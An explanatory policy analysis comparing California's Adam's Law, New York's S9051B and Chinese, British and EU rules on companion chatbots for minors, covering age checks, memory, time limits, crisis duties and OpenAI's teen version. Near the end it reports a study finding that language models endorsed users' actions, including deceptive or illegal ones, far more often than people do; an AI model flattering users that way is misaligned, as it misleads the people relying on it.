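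Adam's Law keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, which depends on what a system can do. To qualify, a chatbot must give adaptive, human-like answers and be able to meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across several conversations. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect the definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as companion apps. It would probably cover ChatGPT, which can remember past conversations and will keep a lonely user company if asked. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* had warned that the same definition in SB 243 left companies unsure which products it covered.

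The law exempts customer service bots, some video game characters and stand-alone voice assistants. It also exempts chatbots that colleges offer only for education or that employers offer only to staff.

A provider that bars minors must establish users' ages and publish how it does so, but it does not need parental controls, risk assessments or audits. Excluding 16-year-olds may therefore be cheaper for a small companion app than building a safe version for them.

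### Checking ages or protecting everyone

From 1 January 2027, a provider must either determine each user's age or give every user the protections meant for minors.

Another California law, the Digital Age Assurance Act, largely determines how chatbot companies learn the ages of their app users. The operating system collects a user's age during account setup. When the user downloads and opens an app, the app requests a signal that puts the user in one of four age bands: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. The law treats the developer as having actual knowledge of the user's age band. A chatbot company that receives an "under 13" signal would also find it hard to deny knowing that the user is a child under COPPA, the federal children's privacy law.

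Like the signal that Chinese phones send in minors' mode, this one misses a child who uses a grandparent's phone.

Chatbots on websites may receive no age signal. Their providers have to use the standard in California's 2024 social media law, which requires a company to have "reasonably determined" that a user is not a minor. According to Eichen and Leong, the attorney general's proposed rules allow face-based age estimates, government identity documents and cryptographic proofs of age, but not self-declaration. A person might therefore use a chatbot's app without a further check but have to show her face or a document to use the same chatbot in a browser.

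A provider that skips age checks has to apply the minors' version to adults too, including limits of one hour per session and two hours a day. It may not change these defaults until it has actual knowledge that the user is an adult. Few adults who use a general-purpose chatbot for work would accept this, so its provider has a strong reason to check ages.

### Time, memory and parents in California

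Most of the duties towards minors start on 1 July 2027. By default, the provider must switch off push notifications and memory of earlier conversations. It must also stop a minor's session after one hour and limit total time with its companion chatbots to two hours a day. Only a parent using an account linked to the child's can change these settings.

These defaults protect a child even if the parents never open the settings, whereas a guardian has to turn on China's minors' mode on phones. They can also get in the way of schoolwork, for which the text has no general exemption. A 17-year-old who has spent two hours on an essay cannot get more time unless a parent links an account. She can still switch to another company's chatbot, because each provider counts only the time spent on its own.

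The memory rule has several exceptions. A chatbot may remember what it needs to keep a child safe or follow her preferences, including educational settings. Providers may store old conversations for users aged 16 and 17 to reopen, but may not use them to build a lasting profile. The text also appears to let providers turn memory on by default for these users if they have effective safeguards, such as preventing the chatbot from returning to earlier talk about dangerous subjects.

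Providers must let parents adjust all four defaults and block access for a child under 16. They must also promote these tools with reminders and tutorials and, from 2028, test every two years whether parents and children can find and use them. The law does not require providers to show parents their child's conversations. But it preserves parents' ability to request the child's data under California's privacy law, and that data could include what the child wrote about them.

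### What the chatbot may say to a minor

Providers must take "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 kinds of behaviour, several of which concern emotional attachment. The chatbot may not express or simulate romantic interest in the child, claim to be human or capable of emotion, or claim to understand her because of a special relationship. It may not encourage her to rely on it for emotional support, praise her excessively, discourage breaks or suggest that she needs to return frequently. It may not present gifts or purchases as necessary to keep the relationship going.

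Under these rules, even "I missed you today" could be a violation, because it implies that the chatbot has emotions. A character that acts as a friend is still lawful if it avoids such claims and doesn't encourage dependence. California therefore allows more than the proposed federal GUARD Act, which would ban companions for minors altogether.

The chatbot also may not encourage self-harm, disordered eating, drinking, drug use or serious harm to others. It may not produce obscene material or sexual deepfakes, or be involved in sexual abuse material. It may not discourage a child from taking a health or safety concern to a suitable adult, or help her hide her use and get round parental controls. Only a chatbot that federal regulators supervise as a medical device may try to diagnose or treat her. Finally, the law prohibits advertisements in the chat that break its data rules.

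Under these rules, a provider may not sell a child's data or target advertisements using what she says about herself. It may show an advertisement based on her age, rough location, device or an interest in a product that she mentions in the session. It can use her personal information only to provide or maintain the service she requested, keep users and the service safe, or meet legal obligations. The list does not include training a new model. A company might argue that it trains models to "maintain" the service, but that would stretch the word if it used the chats to build a different product. The rules could be a large change for teenagers, because COPPA's protection ends at 13.

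### Suicide and self-harm

If a provider finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm by a child, California requires it to either notify a parent with a linked account or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. The provider may not notify the parent if doing so risks serious harm to the child, and it must tell the child when it notifies a parent.

This rule works better than China's for a girl whose father beats her, because the provider can connect her to the 988 crisis line without alerting him. But if the provider knows from a child's conversations with the chatbot that she has seriously hurt herself, California requires it to notify a parent where practicable, with no stated exception for a dangerous parent. A provider could argue that contacting an abuser is not "practicable", but the law does not define the word.

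The provider must also keep conversations for at least three years if they indicate serious self-harm or a risk of it. This duty applies once the provider has sent a parental alert or knows of a death or serious injury. The records could help a family prove what happened, but the company would also be holding some of a child's most sensitive messages.

### Risk assessments, audits and penalties

Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, a provider that admits minors must assess the risks of physical, financial, psychological and privacy harm and of unlawful discrimination. It must explain how it tested for these harms, reduce the risks and publish a high-level safety policy. The law covers psychological harm that is severe and foreseeable to a "reasonable child". An ordinary child may cope easily with a character that upsets a depressed one, so a provider could meet this standard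 and still overlook the children at greatest risk.

Adam's Law also brings back the independent audits that legislators removed from SB 243. An auditor with no financial interest in the provider must examine its compliance every two years and certify the results under penalty of perjury. The provider gives the attorney general a summary and publishes a shorter one. The full report stays confidential, though the attorney general can obtain it for cause.

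| Date | What starts in California |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Duty to determine ages or protect every user as a minor |
| 1 July 2027 | Limits on behaviour, time, memory and data; crisis duties; risk assessments |
| 1 January 2028 | Deadline for the first tests of the safety controls and for a public complaints system at the attorney general's office |
| 1 January 2029 | Deadline for the first audits of existing chatbots |
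| 1 January 2032 | End of the audit exemption for companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue |

The exemption for smaller companies is a serious gap, since an app with modest revenue can still have many young users. There will be another gap in 2027, because Adam's Law deletes SB 243's three extra duties towards minors six months before most of its own replacements start. From January to June, California's chatbot laws will not require break reminders for minors or limit sexual content, though the general suicide protocol will stay in force.

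A public prosecutor can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. If a company negligently left memory on for 10,000 children, the maximum would be $50 million. A harmed child can also sue for actual damages if the provider breaks the rules on crises, safeguards, default settings, AI notices or prohibited behaviour. Emotional harm must amount to serious distress, so a child who has only become lonelier would probably have no claim.

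Business groups objected to the bill. In July, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called its duties too prescriptive and burdensome, according to a California State Assembly analysis. TechNet, which represents technology companies, complained that the bill overlapped with SB 243, and the American Innovators Network argued that start-ups would bear disproportionate costs. The signed text partly addresses these complaints by repealing the overlapping duties towards minors and delaying audits for smaller companies. The Senate approved the final version 39 to 0.

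### New York's twelve unsafe features

New York's simpler law, S9051B, lists features that a chatbot may not have when it talks to a minor, instead of requiring audits and parental tools. Senator Kristen Gonzalez developed it with Attorney General Letitia James and Common Sense Media, according to the New York State Senate. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026.

The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) defines a "covered AI companion" as a generative AI system that people talk or write to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". The system does not have to be able to sustain a relationship, so the definition includes practically every modern chatbot. A customer service bot or a research or technical assistant is exempt only if it cannot respond on other topics. Systems for a company's internal use are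 also exempt.

The law prohibits features that, at any point in an interaction, do any of the following:

1. suggest that the chatbot is a real or fictional person or character that is human, alive or has human emotions;
2. state or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or is an authority figure;
3. present output as the chatbot's personal opinions or emotional appeals, even if the user asks for them;
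4. flatter the user or engage in sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear);
5. ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions, or comment on them beyond a direct response;
6. use information about the user's health, well-being or personal matters from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago;
7. deceive minors about the chatbot's mechanical and non-sentient nature;
8. simulate companionship or deceive minors in any other way that the attorney general identifies by regulation;
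9. approve of, encourage or help with suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, or the illegal or excessive use of drugs or alcohol;
10. encourage secrecy about the chats, isolation, or avoiding help from professionals or suitable adults;
11. put user engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails;
12. produce, describe or facilitate sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material.

The list goes further than China's ban, because it prohibits virtual friends as well as virtual partners. Both imply a personal relationship.

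Some of the wording also covers harmless uses. A chatbot that plays Napoleon in a history lesson suggests that it is a human character, and one that introduces itself as "your maths tutor" implies a professional relationship. There is no general exemption for education. If a 16-year-old asks which of two essay openings is better, the chatbot can list the strengths of each but should avoid presenting its preference as a personal opinion.

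New York's memory rule could make a chatbot less safe because, unlike California's law and the EU's proposed KIDS Act, it has no exception for safety. If a boy mentions his peanut allergy on Monday and asks for a biscuit recipe on Tuesday, the chatbot is not allowed to use what he said about the allergy, because it is health information from an earlier session. The same applies if he mentioned wanting to die, although the 2025 companion law still requires a companion to respond if he expresses suicidal thoughts again.

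### Age checks and enforcement in New York

Under S9051B, a provider may not offer the listed features to anyone until it has used a permitted method to determine that the person is not a known minor. A provider could avoid age checks by removing those features for everyone, but adults would then lose personalised memory and any character that acts human. Most summaries describe the law slightly differently, as a duty to verify ages. For example, *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) reports that companies must verify each user's age from 1 January.

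The attorney general can write detailed rules on age checks. Until such rules or those under New York's social media law take effect, a provider must follow the requirements in the statute:

- The method must reasonably guard against evasion and keep as little data as possible.
- A provider can believe a user who claims to be a minor, but not one who only claims to be an adult.
- Users must have a choice of methods, including at least one that does not use government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the provider.
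- The provider may use the information only to determine age and must delete it immediately afterwards, unless another law requires it to keep the information.

The deletion rule clearly covers a passport scan or a photograph of a face, but whether it covers the result of the age check is less clear. If the provider could not record that a user had passed, it would have to check her age at every visit, so regulators will probably allow a simple "adult" label on the account.

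Only the attorney general can enforce the law. The penalty is up to $25,000 per violation, and a court can also order a company to hand over its profits or destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The maximum penalty is very hard to predict because the text doesn't specify whether a defective feature counts as one violation or as a separate violation for each affected child or message. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) notes that the original bill would have let injured users sue for punitive damages, but the signed version gives them no right to sue.

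| Subject | California's Adam's Law | New York's S9051B |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots covered | Those capable of meeting social needs and sustaining a relationship | Nearly all generative AI chatbots |
| Virtual friend | Allowed within limits | Prohibited |
| Memory | Off by default, with exceptions; a parent can turn it on | No personal information from earlier sessions or after 12 hours |
| Time limit | One hour per session and two hours a day by default | None; the 2025 law's three-hour reminder still applies to companions |
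| Parental controls | Required | Not required |
| Independent audits | Every two years, with first deadlines from 2029 | Not required |
| Who can sue | Public prosecutors, harmed children and their parents | Attorney general |
| Maximum civil penalty | $15,000 per child for each intentional violation | $25,000 per violation |

The signed text gives a start date of 1 January 2027, but Bot Mutiny found a news report that gave 1 June. The date could still change, because New York's governor can negotiate "chapter amendments" that alter a bill after it is signed, as MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026) explains.

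### Supporters and critics

Supporters of the New York law argue that companies should not give children products designed to imitate affection. At the signing, Hochul described a letter from a California mother whose 16-year-old son had told a chatbot, but not his parents, that he wanted to die. *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse) reports that Hochul said minors would no longer have access to chatbots that pretend to be their friends, boyfriends or girlfriends. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns for tighter regulation of technology companies, welcomed the legislature's unanimous vote in June after companies had weakened or defeated bills in other states.

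Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, which helped develop the bill, called New York's law the strongest of its kind in the country, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). That is a fair description of the law's limits on conversation, but California does more to check whether companies comply.

The best criticism is that the wording is vague. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". If a girl writes that her dog has died and the chatbot replies "I'm so sorry", it has arguably suggested that it has human emotions. The attorney general is unlikely to sue over that reply, but a cautious company might train its chatbot to answer coldly, which could be worse for a child who has nobody else to tell.

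This could change many conversations. Yanes cites a June study by the research organisation RAND, in which 19.2% of 12- to 21-year-olds had used a chatbot for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. The law allows a chatbot to respond directly to them, including by suggesting they talk to an adult, but discourages it from asking how they feel.

The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo from New York's main business lobby, argued that an earlier version of the bill would effectively ban minors from tools they increasingly need. It also found that the duty to verify ages contradicted the definition of a minor as someone the company actually knows is under 18. The signed text keeps that definition but requires an age check before a provider can offer the listed features, so a company cannot avoid the law by not learning its users' ages. The Business Council's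 concern about educational tools remains valid because the exemptions are narrow.

Digital rights groups have broader doubts. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* warns that child safety rules could have unintended effects. Loss of privacy is an obvious example, since both states push providers of general-purpose chatbots to check adults' ages too. New York's deletion rule and its choice of age-check methods reduce this loss but do not eliminate it.

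### What other states chose

By July 2026, 12 states had passed chatbot safety laws, according to LaCasse. Many apply their protections for minors only if a company knows, or has reason to know, that a user is under 18. Eichen and Leong report that Colorado instead requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service. Its draft rules would accept largely the same methods as California's.

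Other legislatures considered weaker bills. In March, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared six bills modelled on a new Oregon law. Five exempted chatbots built into another service, which could have excluded some of Meta's and Google's products. Where the limits on lawsuits were strictest, only the attorney general could enforce the rules. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance argued that these bills would let legislators believe they had solved the problem while children remained unprotected.

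Google supported three of the six bills. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies have tried to word state safety rules to exempt some of their key products. An exemption for built-in chatbots is hard to justify for children, since many first encounter AI inside an app they already use. The industry group Chamber of Progress defends narrower rules by arguing that even a duty to act on "reasonable certainty" about age could make companies collect more data on everyone.

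States can also sue without a chatbot law. In October 2026, eight of them sued OpenAI under their general consumer protection laws, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults, according to ABC News.

### Challenges in court

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have challenged Adam's Law or S9051B in court. New York's law is probably easier to challenge under the First Amendment, because it restricts opinions and flattery as well as dangerous or sexual material. California's law requires "reasonable measures", which gives companies more flexibility, but its limits on what a chatbot may say could face the same objection.

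NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, has already challenged two of New York's social media laws. On 13 November it sued over compulsory warning messages. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) describes these messages as forcing websites to speak for the state. A similar argument against chatbot notices would be weaker, because "you are talking to an AI" is a plain fact about the product.

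Later that month NetChoice sued over the SAFE for Kids Act, which restricts personalised feeds for minors. It argues that the act violates the First Amendment (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids' online laws*). The act's rules are due to take effect on 25 January 2027 (*NetChoice sues to block New York's social media feed rules before January*, 2026). S9051B relies on these rules for its age checks. If a judge blocks the rules, chatbot providers will have to keep using S9051B's own temporary requirements.

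## One conversation under every set of rules

A 15-year-old girl opens a companion app at 20:30 on 1 January 2027 and stays for three hours. The app has one character, which the company wrote. It does not search the web, and nobody else can see her chats. She gave her real age when she signed up, and no parent has linked an account to hers. During the evening she does five things:

- At 20:40 she asks the character to be her boyfriend.
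- At 21:15 she tells it a secret. She sees the school counsellor about depression, and her parents do not know.
- At 22:00, for a history essay, she asks what happened in Beijing in June 1989, when the army killed pro-democracy protesters.
- At 22:50 she writes that she is going to hurt herself tonight.
- At 23:30 she says she is leaving.

The table shows what the provider must, may or must not do if she lives in Shanghai, London, Paris, Los Angeles or New York. "No rule" means no child safety, data or AI law in force on that day covers that moment in the conversation. After an injury, her family could still sue under general law, such as negligence law.

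| Moment | China | UK | EU (France) | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20:30, she opens the app | Must tell her it is an AI and put her in minors' mode | Must give her high-privacy settings; no rule on an AI notice | Must tell her it is an AI unless that is obvious | Must tell her it is an AI only if a reasonable person would think it human | Must tell her it is not human |
| 20:40, boyfriend | Must refuse | No rule; may agree | May agree, unless this exploits her age and is likely to cause significant harm | May agree; from July, must take reasonable measures to prevent it | Must refuse |
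| 21:15, secret | May remember it; must get her separate consent to train on it | Must justify keeping it; memory should probably be off by default | Must have a legal ground, and usually her explicit consent | May remember it; from July, memory is off by default | May use it tonight; must not use it in later sessions |
| 22:00, political question | Must not break the rules on political content | No rule; may answer | No rule; may answer | No rule; may answer | May answer, but not with its own opinion |
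| 22:30, two hours of use | Must remind her to watch the time | No rule | No rule | No rule; from July, must end the chat by now | No rule until three hours |
| 22:50, self-harm | Must offer help and contact her guardian or emergency contact | No rule on how to respond | No rule on how to respond | Must refer her to a crisis service | Must refer her to a crisis service |
| 23:30, she leaves | Must stop promptly | May ask her to stay, but should not use her data to do it | May ask her to stay, within the ban on exploiting her age | May ask her to stay; from July, must take reasonable measures not to discourage breaks | Must not make emotional appeals |

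California's requirements depend heavily on the date. The older duties towards minors end on 1 January, and most of Adam's Law doesn't start until 1 July. The provider has to find out that she is 15 or plan to protect everyone, but for the six months in between it has to do very little with that information.

### The largest differences

In Shanghai and New York, the character must refuse to be her boyfriend. In Shanghai it can then offer to be her friend, because Article 14 of China's 2026 Measures bans virtual partners, relatives and other "intimate relationships" but probably not friendships. It can't do that in New York, because the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that became S9051B, prohibits any output that implies a personal relationship. The law firm Fox Rothschild contrasts this outright ban with earlier state laws on companions,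 which required "reasonable measures". California keeps that softer wording, so from July a provider there could defend a single romantic reply by showing that it had trained and tested the character properly.

The rules differ even more on what the provider must do if she threatens to hurt herself. In Shanghai it must involve her family. In Los Angeles and New York it must give her details of a crisis service, but nobody has to tell her parents. WSHU (2025), a public radio station, reports that companies in New York must also have a plan for detecting such messages. In London and Paris a decent company would offer help, but no rule requires the provider of a private companion to respond at all, which is the worst gap in the table.

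The exit rules could get in the way of that help. Suppose that at 23:30 the character replies, "Please don't go until you have talked to someone." In Shanghai this may break Article 19, which forbids providers from delaying a user who wants to leave by continuing the conversation, and has no exception for emergencies. In New York it could count as an emotional appeal, and in Los Angeles, from July, as discouraging a break. A regulator is unlikely to punish that reply, but a company that trains its chatbot never to plead with a child may also train it not to say this. It is safer to give her the crisis number at 22:50, while she is still talking. In Shanghai, the provider can contact her guardian even after she has closed the app.

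Time limits could stop her from sending the 22:50 message. From July, the Californian provider has to end her session at 21:30. Adam's Law, in the text that GovBuddy publishes, sets no minimum wait between sessions, so she could perhaps start another at once. The daily limit of two hours would then end the chat at 22:30, twenty minutes before she would have written that she is going to hurt herself. She might be asleep by 22:50 and never feel that way, or she might feel just as bad and have nobody to tell. The law makes no exception to the time limit for a child in crisis. In Shanghai, she could also be cut off before 22:50 if her parents had turned on minors' mode on her phone, which by default shuts apps by 22:00.

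New York's three-hour notice falls due just as she leaves.

European law protects the secret best. Information about depression is health data, so a company in London or Paris needs a strong legal ground to keep it and usually her explicit consent. In France she can give that consent at 15. In Germany she would need a parent's agreement, so the parent would learn that she uses the app. China also treats the secret as sensitive, so the provider needs her separate consent to train a model on it. She can also delete the chat there.

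American protection is patchier. Federal privacy law leaves out 13- to 17-year-olds, as Xin Yanyan of Fudan University notes, but California's general privacy law lets her have her data deleted, and New York's Child Data Protection Act covers her age group. S9051B also limits what the character can do with the secret. At 22:50 it may suggest that she call the counsellor she mentioned, but the next evening it must not bring the counsellor up. When she confides in it, it also has to avoid reassurances such as "This stays between us", because the law prohibits encouraging a minor to keep her chats secret.

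Only China restricts what she can learn about 1989. In City-Yuwa's translation, Article 8 bans content that incites subversion, spreads rumours or promotes "historical nihilism", the official term for accounts of history that challenge the Communist Party's own. The article doesn't name any event, but the character would have to refuse or give an answer acceptable to the authorities. In the other four places, it can tell her what happened. New York's law, however, says a chatbot may not give a minor its personal opinion on anything, so the character could describe the killings and what historians have concluded, but not say, "I think the government was wrong."

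### If she is 12

If the girl is 12, the law changes who has to agree to the chat much more than what the character may say.

In China, her guardian must consent before she uses the companion and before the provider handles her data. In the United States, the federal children's privacy law (COPPA) now applies because the provider knows her age, and a parent must consent before the provider collects her messages. In Britain and every EU country, a parent must approve any use of her data that relies on consent.

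The rules on the conversation itself hardly change if the girl is 12. China and New York still forbid a virtual boyfriend, and Britain has no rule against one. A European regulator would find it easier to argue that the app exploits her age, and under the UK Children's Code the app should give simpler explanations to a child of 10 to 12. But if a parent approves the data use without trying the app, a 12-year-old in London could have the same virtual boyfriend as a 15-year-old.

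### Rational individuals and members of a family

Xin traces such differences to two views of the user. After comparing Chinese and American rules on transparency, harm, privacy, safety and accountability, Xin concludes that American law treats a chatbot as a neutral tool and its user as a rational individual who decides how close the relationship becomes and bears the consequences. The law intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide. Chinese law, in Xin's account, treats the user as vulnerable and as part of a family and a society, so it requires the company to build values into the product and involves relatives when something goes wrong.

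The 2025 state laws support this reading. California required a general notice only where a "reasonable person" might take the chatbot for a human. Both states required companies to respond to suicide and self-harm, but neither dealt with dependence directly. An early version of California's bill would have stopped chatbots from giving minors unpredictable rewards, as slot machines do. The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that the evidence of addiction was too weak to justify government action, and legislators dropped the clause.

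Xin adds a constitutional explanation. American courts have held that computer code can be speech, and the Supreme Court indicated in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about what to show its users. A legislature that regulates a chatbot's design therefore risks losing in court, whatever it believes about the rationality of teenagers. This somewhat weakens Xin's larger claim, because some of the restraint in American law may reflect fear of lawsuits and lobbying more than a theory of human nature.

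*我们还是理性人吗？* ("Are we still rational people?", Xin and colleagues, 2026) develops the argument. Consumer law, as they describe it, often relies on the reasoning that a notice gives people the facts and their consent shows that they accept the risk, so the company can leave the risk with them. This works tolerably well for a product that people can judge before they buy it. But the danger of a companion chatbot grows during use, as it remembers, comforts and flatters, so a girl can come to depend on her AI boyfriend even though she knows he is software.

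They also object to treating most users as rational and minors as the exception. One study they cite, published in *Science* in March 2026, found that 11 leading language models endorsed users' actions about 49% more often than people did, even when those actions involved deception or breaking the law. Another analysed 6,396 Reddit threads, mostly by adults, and found reports of dependence and something like withdrawal. People who post about chatbots on Reddit are hardly typical, so the study shows that adults can become dependent but not how many do.

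The argument needs more care with the "reasonable person", which comes from negligence law, where courts use it as an outside standard for judging conduct, as Xin and colleagues explain. A law that depends on whether a reasonable person would be misled sets a test for the company and does not have to assume that real users are reasonable.

### How the argument fares after 2026

Xin compared a Chinese draft with enacted American laws. Bills usually lose some of their strictest clauses before they become law, so the comparison favored China. Xin's footnotes record some of the changes in the final Chinese text of April 2026, but the American laws of that autumn came too late for the article.

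Those laws regulate what Xin found missing. New York bans flattery, emotional appeals and simulated relationships with minors. From July, California will require measures against excessive praise, claims of a special bond and encouragement to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that states are moving beyond notices and crisis protocols to regulating chatbot design.

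California even adopted much of what Xin's team recommended. In July 2026 they called for four things: 

1. spotting signs of an unhealthy relationship, such as dependence on the chatbot alone or withdrawal from other people;
2. increasing protection as risk builds up during a long conversation;
3. adding "protective friction", such as forced breaks, late-night limits and referral to a human;
4. keeping records that let reviewers trace and correct what went wrong.

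Two months later, Governor Newsom signed a law that sets hour-long sessions, requires risk assessments and outside audits, and bans encouraging emotional reliance. It does least about the second item, because most of its limits apply equally to cheerful and desperate children.

Xin's team was right to expect American regulation to advance step by step, starting with vulnerable groups, since the new protections are for minors. Xin's description of American law still holds for adults. If the girl were 19, a New York provider that had checked her age could let its chatbot flatter her, plead with her and act as her boyfriend.

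But the same is partly true for Chinese adults. A 19-year-old in Shanghai may have a virtual partner, and after two hours she gets a reminder that she can dismiss. The Measures do forbid companies from inducing dependence in users of any age, but nobody yet knows how strictly regulators will interpret that ban. Neither American state has a similar one.

China's final text also moved towards individual choice in some respects. According to Xin's footnotes, it dropped a draft provision that would have let guardians have a child's past chats deleted. But the rule on minors' romances became stricter.

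The clearest remaining difference is in how companies build the model. In China, Article 11 requires training data for companions to conform to "socialist core values". California and New York list behaviour that they consider dangerous to children, but don't tell companies which values to teach. New York's law calls the banned features "unsafe". The 2026 laws are closer to product safety rules, such as a ban on small toy parts that a toddler could swallow, than to rational choice.

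### A child with rights of her own

Xin's comparison leaves out Britain and the EU, which fit neither description. Their main laws are based on the child's own rights, especially over her data. Neither the UK Children's Code nor the EU's GDPR relies on a 15-year-old to read privacy notices carefully and choose well. Under the Code, the company has to make the safer option the default and explain why if it doesn't.

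This approach treats her as an individual, though not as an adult. It also gives her some protection from her family, because the Code requires parental monitoring to be visible to her.

The table shows its weakness. Data law covers the secret thoroughly, but offers little on the boyfriend and nothing specific on her threat to hurt herself, because those concern what the character does to her more than what the company does with her information. Children's rights can cover more than data, since the UN Convention also gives children a right to protection from harm. Britain and the EU chose data protection as their main tool, and it was the wrong one for parts of this conversation. The British rules on chatbots and the EU KIDS Act should fill several of the gaps if they come into force.

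The EU's AI Act already has one rule that resembles the Chinese view. Its ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities is based on the idea that a notice is not always enough. Xin's team would probably find the ban too narrow, because it ties vulnerability to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. They draw on research in which anyone can be vulnerable and a product can make that vulnerability worse. A 40-year-old who turns to an AI companion after a divorce may be as easy to manipulate as the girl, but she would be hard to place in any of the Act's categories.

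### Parents and a teenager's privacy

At 22:50 the girl's safety and her privacy conflict. The case for telling her parents is strong, because a parent can sit with her, lock away the medicine and take her to hospital. A chatbot can do none of these things, and a crisis line helps only if she decides to call it.

One argument against calling the girl's father is that she may stop telling the app anything if she finds out, and the provider will then miss the next warning. Another is that some parents cause the danger. California's July rule on alerts makes an exception for such parents, but China's rule does not.

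Article 13 leaves some room for her privacy. It requires the provider to protect users' privacy and personal information while responding to a crisis, and does not specify what to tell the family. The provider could therefore tell her parents that she may hurt herself tonight without mentioning the counsellor. The Measures also call for a guardian or an emergency contact, so an app could invite a teenager to name an aunt or an older sister at registration. This would cost the company almost nothing and could greatly help a girl who is afraid of her father.

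In Los Angeles, no parent has linked an account to the girl's, so from July the provider can get her help only through the crisis line. Where a parent has linked one, the law requires the app to explain to the child beforehand that it may alert that parent to signs of danger. This is fairer than letting her find out afterwards because she can decide what to write, but a frightened child may decide to write nothing.

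Ordinary supervision is harder to justify than an emergency call. A parent who reads that his daughter likes a boy in her class has prevented no harm, and she has lost a place to think aloud. China requires providers to give guardians only an overview, not the messages, which is a sensible limit for a 15-year-old. Dropping the draft's rule on deletion may also have helped teenagers, because an abusive parent could have used the rule to erase a child's account of the abuse.

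Of the five systems, California's July rules handle the emergency best on paper, since they account for dangerous parents and require honesty with the child. China's handle it best for a girl who has loving parents and would never have called a crisis line herself. Most children probably have loving parents, so the Chinese rule may save more lives even though it puts some children at greater risk. There are no figures yet on how large either group is among children who tell a chatbot that they want to hurt themselves.

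### Child protection and political control in one article

Article 8 of China's Measures puts child protection and political censorship in the same list. The first item bans inciting subversion and violating socialist core values, along with pornography, gambling and violence. Later items protect against suicide, "bad habits" and dependence. The same agencies enforce every item, with the same fines.

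Most of the evidence suggests that child safety is not a pretext for censorship in China. A government interested only in censorship would not need to ban virtual boyfriends or require apps to let children leave. California and New York have passed similar rules without that motive. The known cases against Chinese companion apps have mainly concerned sexual content, but this is weaker evidence because companies filter political answers before anyone sees them, so regulators would rarely need to step in.

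The political items are standard wording in rules on all kinds of internet services, as a Chinese lawyer could add, but the combination still has drawbacks for the girl. When the character refuses her question about 1989, it doesn't make her safer or help her write her essay. An adult would get the same refusal. She also has a right to information under the UN Convention, which binds China.

The combination also makes the child safety rules harder to trust. If regulators close an app for violating Article 8, parents may not be able to tell whether it endangered children or discussed politics. The safety assessments that might show the reason go to the authorities, and nobody has to publish them. Vague phrases such as "bad habits" would be less worrying if a child protection agency with no political duties interpreted them.

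Western rules can also keep legitimate information from children, and New York's ban on opinions may do so. But an American company can challenge such a rule in court. Under S9051B, if a judge strikes down one part, the rest stays in force, so a court could strike down the ban on opinions and leave the ban on virtual boyfriends in place. Chinese courts have no comparable power to remove the political items from Article 8 while keeping the protections for children.

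## What companies have built for minors

OpenAI built a restricted version of ChatGPT for teenagers, while Character.AI stopped letting them have open-ended chats. In China, ByteDance and Alibaba removed user-made characters for both adults and children. All of these measures can reduce emotional attachment, but only removing the characters for everyone works without knowing a user's age.

ChatGPT for Teens, launched on 18 August 2026, is a set of instructions, filters and settings that ChatGPT turns on for users aged 13 to 17, not a separate app or model. *ChatGPT for Teens*, a risk assessment the Youth AI Safety Institute published on 7 October, draws on more than 4,000 prompts sent by researchers posing as teenagers, roughly half before the launch and half after it.

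The institute, which belongs to Common Sense Media, rated the product an "unacceptable risk" and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT. OpenAI replied that the tests did not reflect how its safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026). Common Sense Media campaigns for stricter laws and helped develop New York's. The overall rating depends on the organization's own standards, so the individual results are more useful.

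### How ChatGPT identifies teenagers

OpenAI automatically places users who give an age between 13 and 17 in the teen version of ChatGPT. It does the same for users its software estimates to be under 18, even if they gave an adult's birth date. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the software bases its estimate on the general topics people discuss, when and how they use ChatGPT, and how long they have had the account. The estimate can change, so OpenAI may later move an adult into the teen version.

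She then gets an email and a prompt to prove her age through an outside company, Persona. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, an identity document or both. It deletes them within seven days and sends OpenAI only a date of birth or an estimated age. After that, OpenAI stops estimating her age. Where the check is available, adults can also take it before any mistake happens, if they don't want OpenAI to keep analysing their habits to estimate their age. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults resented having to give more personal details to correct the software's error.

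The software can also mistake a minor for an adult, which leaves the child unprotected. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that it misclassified minors as adults about 12% of the time. Those minors would get the adult version.

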